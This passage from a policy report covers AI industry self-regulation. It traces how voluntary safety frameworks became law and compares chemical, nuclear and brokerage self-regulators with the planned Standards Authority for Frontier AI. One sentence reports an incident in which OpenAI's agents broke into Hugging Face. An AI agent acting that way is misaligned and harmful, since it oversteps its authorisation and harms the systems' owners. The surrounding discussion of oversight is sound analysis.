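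A still looser set of promises followed on 4 December, when the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, published ten Dumfries House Principles after talks that King Charles had started in September. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system". They contain no deadline or specific action, so nobody can score companies on them as Wang and colleagues did for the White House pledge.

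### How safety frameworks became law

Of the promises AI companies have made together, the promise to adopt safety frameworks is the most likely to have had a lasting effect. One company adopted a framework voluntarily, others promised to do the same, and governments then began to require them.

| Date | Step | Who needs a framework | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, by its own choice | None |
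| May 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul pledge | Sixteen signatories, later twenty | None |
| August 2025 | EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models begin | Their developers, if they follow the official code of practice | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
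| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

Laws in California and New York require developers to publish the framework, whereas under the EU's code, a company gives it to the AI Office, the regulator in Brussels. A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in some other way that it obeys the AI Act.

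Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there could have caused at most nine of the twelve. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Several, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, appeared within about a week of the Paris summit's opening.

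This timing is the best evidence that the pledge mattered. No law required a framework in February 2025, and customers had no obvious reason to want one that week. The pledge had set a deadline, and journalists and campaigners were keeping lists of which companies had met it. The pledge probably led some companies to publish sooner, and it may also have persuaded a few that would not otherwise have published at all. However, eight signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

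Companies also had reason to expect laws. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to write safety plans. The governor vetoed it, but a company that expected a similar bill to follow might have started work on a framework even without the Seoul commitments. Competition could also have led companies to write frameworks once OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had them, since a large business customer might ask why another supplier did not.

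The frameworks probably made the later laws easier to pass. Once most leading developers publish a framework, they cannot easily argue that a law requiring one would be impossible to follow. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, saying it would formalize what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. The law cost Anthropic little and prevented competitors from saving money by doing less. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, so a bill based on the companies' own practice may have been the only kind that could pass.

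That also limited what the laws demand. Under SB 53 each company still writes its own framework, and it may remove trade secrets from the published version. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, which no pledge allowed, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague unless regulators insist on precise ones, because a promise to test "as appropriate" probably cannot be broken, unlike a promise to run a specific test before every release.

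When the companies signed the pledge in Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported. The record since then supports him. The pledge helped spread the practice from three companies to twelve and gave lawmakers a model to copy, but only the laws can apply to a large developer that never signed, or punish one that signed and published nothing.

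## What self-regulation in other industries shows, and the planned AI standards authority

AI companies have signed several pledges, but none created a body that can punish a company for breaking one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a standing body that would write safety standards for the most advanced models. American chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers set up bodies of this kind decades ago, and the results varied widely among the three industries.

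### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies then faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. In 1989 their trade association started Responsible Care, a programme with codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and dealings with the public. Every member had to take part. But members reported on their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks. In the programme's first decade, the association was not known to have expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

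Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 paper, "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions". They used the reports that US law requires many factories to file on the toxic chemicals they release. Their data covered about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals, then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. If similar plants released 100 units on average, a plant that released 150 counted as dirtier than expected.

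King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies outside the association. Members' pollution fell during these years, as the association often pointed out, but non-members' pollution fell too. They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

They also found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to take part. The companies that already did more for safety seem to have joined AI pledges first, but a company with a poor record may have more to gain from a respectable programme. Penalties might keep such companies out. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that the forestry industry's programme, which did expel companies, tended to attract cleaner companies.

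Responsible Care did help its members' reputations. Michael Barnett and King reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company usually lowered the share prices of others, but by less after the programme began. Investors may have believed that members had become safer, or that the public would blame the industry less.

In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify its members. Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger made the evidence on the programme more mixed. In one, they used statistical methods meant to correct for the kind of company that joins, and estimated that plants in the programme released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside it. In the other, they estimated that the programme had cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Members may have followed the codes mainly where it saved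 them money, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

Both studies use data that end in 2001, before certification became compulsory, so they can't show whether audits solved the problem. There is much less evidence on the years since.

### Nuclear operators and confidential inspection

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public trust in every nuclear operator, including the careful ones. Before the end of the year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the harm that an accident at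 one plant could do to all the operators.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies' plants. They watch operators at work, look for bad habits and give the plant a score from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO reports privately to the plant's owner. It has also shown the scores at a closed annual meeting of chief executives, where those with badly run plants had to face colleagues whose businesses they were endangering.

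Nuclear operators also share one another's losses. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every operator must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million for each reactor an operator has. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's scores when setting premiums. A poor score can therefore raise a company's premiums even if no outsider hears of it.

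Pressure from other companies was not always enough without government action. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left.

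INPO does not publish its plant inspection reports. It argues that staff speak more frankly when they know their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports on safety incidents that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential, because INPO did not normally release such reports to the public.

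Serious safety incidents at American reactors became much rarer after the mid-1980s. INPO's share of the credit is hard to measure because every operator had joined, which left researchers no group of non-members like the one King and Lenox used, and because the NRC had also become stricter. But INPO at least shows that an industry can inspect itself strictly while telling the public very little, if someone who sees the findings can act on them. At Peach Bottom, this required a regulator with the power to close the plant.

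The Frontier Model Forum, through which six AI developers share safety information, is about as confidential as INPO but has no known inspections or scores. AI companies also have less reason to accept them. In 1979 most electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another plant was not a competitor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced the same difficulty when it recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, because oil companies compete and guard their technology.

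AI companies do share some exposure to each other's accidents, mostly through public distrust and stricter laws. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. But unlike nuclear operators, AI companies don't have to pay for damage a competitor causes.

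### How FINRA governs stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation, funded largely by the brokerage firms it regulates. It took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor dates from 1939. The law requires nearly every American firm that buys and sells securities for the public to belong. Unlike a chemical company in a trade association, a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't simply leave.

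FINRA writes rules, examines firms' records and runs disciplinary hearings. It can fine or suspend a firm or broker, or bar them from the business. Customers can look up a broker's disciplinary history for free in BrokerCheck, an online database. FINRA is therefore much more open than INPO about who has broken its rules, though it keeps most of its routine examinations confidential.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without a government agency reviewing the decision first.

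Even these powers do not guarantee success. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran one of the largest frauds in history, which collapsed in 2008. The fraud took place in his investment advice business, which FINRA had no authority to examine. An AI self-regulator could have a similar gap if it tested the models that companies sell but not the more powerful ones they use internally.

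### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA. The body would be US-led but not a new federal agency, according to JRJ's Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly advance AI safety standards body* (2026). It would test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire leading technical experts and pay for computing power.

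Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working on the idea with the other two. On 24 September The Information reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December the companies had not announced a launch.

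The companies had first wanted a federal role. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to Li Jia's Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation*. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new AI rules. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

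Li lists four main tasks in the plan:

- supporting tests of models by outside organisations before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- certifying independent auditors

The last two would address weaknesses in the Joint Commitment that company heads signed at the White House in September, which lets each company write its own minimum standards and hire its own auditor. If SAFA decided who was qualified to audit, a company could not simply choose the most lenient firm. But the founders would fund the body that certifies their auditors, so they might still influence which firms it approves.

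The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want SAFA to help. If both tested models, they could repeat each other's work, or a company might point to a pass from SAFA when CAISI had concerns.

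SAFA's coverage is also unclear. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably be outside its first round of assessments, though they could come under its standards if their models reached a certain level of ability. SAFA would set that level, so its founders would help determine when the rules applied to their competitors.

The people the working group has considered for the leadership include Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a testing organisation outside the companies, and Paul Christiano, who has ties to one of the founders through his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the government's testers as an adviser to CAISI. The group had not approached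 everyone on its list.

None of the reports describes what SAFA could do to a company that failed a test or hid an incident. Stan noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The table compares the plan with the three older bodies.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | In theory, but it would lose insurance | No, if it deals with the public | Apparently yes |
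| Who checks? | The company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants | FINRA's examiners | Outside testers and auditors, and perhaps SAFA |
| Penalty | None known to have been used | Higher premiums and pressure from other operators | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not set out |
| Government agency behind it | None | NRC | SEC | None |
| What the public learns | Companies' own reports and industry totals | Almost nothing about individual plants | Disciplinary records | Not set out |

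SAFA looks more like the early Responsible Care programme than like FINRA in terms of penalties and government backing. Outside testing would be an important improvement on Responsible Care, in which chemical companies judged themselves. But a test matters less if a company can ignore the result without penalty, and as far as anyone has said, a developer that left SAFA could continue to sell its models.

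SAFA might gain some power without a law. If insurers charged more for companies without its certificate, or large customers refused to buy from them, leaving SAFA would become expensive, as leaving is for a nuclear operator. But if the founders themselves agreed to exclude a developer from the market, they could violate antitrust law.

The incident rules would matter most for disclosure. They could require companies to publish incident reports, or only to send them to SAFA or other members. A confidential system might lead engineers to report more near misses, as INPO hopes its own secrecy does. But INPO can warn a government agency that can close a plant, while SAFA's founders are planning without government oversight.

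### Why supporters want it and critics do not

Supporters argue that an industry body can recruit people who understand the latest models and pay them competitively, which a government office may struggle to do. Hassabis argues for industry funding on these grounds. A private body can also start before Congress agrees on a law. A common standard gives each company some assurance that its rivals are taking the same precautions, so it loses less by delaying a release.

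The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify that companies meet them. They disagree about how much power the federal government should have over that body. This may help explain why the reports describe SAFA's tasks in more detail than its powers.

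Some critics think the companies should not be in charge at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's argument that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

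Competitors worry about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who was writing them. Cohere sells its own models and would prefer not to follow rules that its larger rivals wrote, but his objection may still be valid, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%.

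David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the same point about the law Amodei proposed in November. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would get rules they could afford to follow and start-ups could not. SAFA could reduce this problem by testing only the most capable models. But then it would miss a dangerous model just below its threshold, and its founders would pay costs that Meta and others avoided.

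Some critics expect SAFA to be too lenient, and others expect it to be too demanding. It could be both, because a standard that requires a lot of paperwork but never stops a release would burden small companies without making large ones safer.

Li recounts a simpler doubt from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which is that companies and officials sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. If the Forum had developed effective safety standards, its founders would have had less need for SAFA three years later.

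### Does self-regulation prevent laws or prepare for them?

Companies may regulate themselves to avoid stricter government regulation. In a 2000 paper, "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare", the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how this works. In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If companies have already done enough, the extra gain from a law is too small to justify the campaign.

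When companies forestall a law by taking voluntary precautions, the result is not always bad for the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law is worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it costs 4, so the public gains 6 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily take precautions worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies avoid the strict law, and the public gains 7 instead of 6.

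Maxwell and his colleagues also found that releases of toxic chemicals in American states fell faster from 1988 to 1992 where more people belonged to conservation groups. This suggests that companies did more to cut pollution when a law was a more credible threat. By the same reasoning, AI companies would do less voluntarily if they thought Congress was unlikely to act.

The result changes if people can't see what the companies are doing. If the precautions seem to be worth 7 but are worth only 2, the public still does not campaign, and it gets 2 instead of the 6 it could have had. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely. A self-regulator that published its test results would let people judge whether they still needed a law, while one that published only a list of approved companies would not.

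SAFA's founders first sought a federal role and lost it, which suggests that they were not simply trying to avoid regulation. All three have also published blueprints for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). On 30 November Amodei went further and proposed letting the government stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. He argued that only a law could make every company comply, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

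However, companies risk little by supporting a law when none is likely to pass. VandeHei and Allen pointed out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. The companies' support will be easier to judge if Congress gets close to passing a specific bill and they have to decide whether to back its penalties. OpenAI and Google opposed California's stricter safety bill in 2024.

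Meta and Nvidia fit the theory better. Their chief executives opposed new AI rules but signed the voluntary Joint Commitment in September. They may have hoped a mild promise would make a law seem unnecessary, though they may also have found it hard to refuse the president.

The opposing argument is that voluntary standards make laws easier to write and pass. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules that it hopes to formalise. For example, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company. If that goes well, it could prepare the way for a law requiring such access, as the companies' own safety frameworks did for the state laws.

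FINRA's history is a closer parallel to SAFA. In 1933 American investment bankers adopted a code of conduct under a federal programme for industrial recovery. When the Supreme Court struck down the programme in 1935, the code lost its legal force. The bankers set up a private body to keep the code going but could not force anyone to follow it. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the SEC and discipline their members, and the private body became the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor.

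The voluntary body helped lead to the law, but Congress had already created a regulator, the SEC, in 1934. SAFA's founders have no equivalent agency to supervise them. The brokers also had a long time to improve their self-regulation, because Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all of them until 1983.
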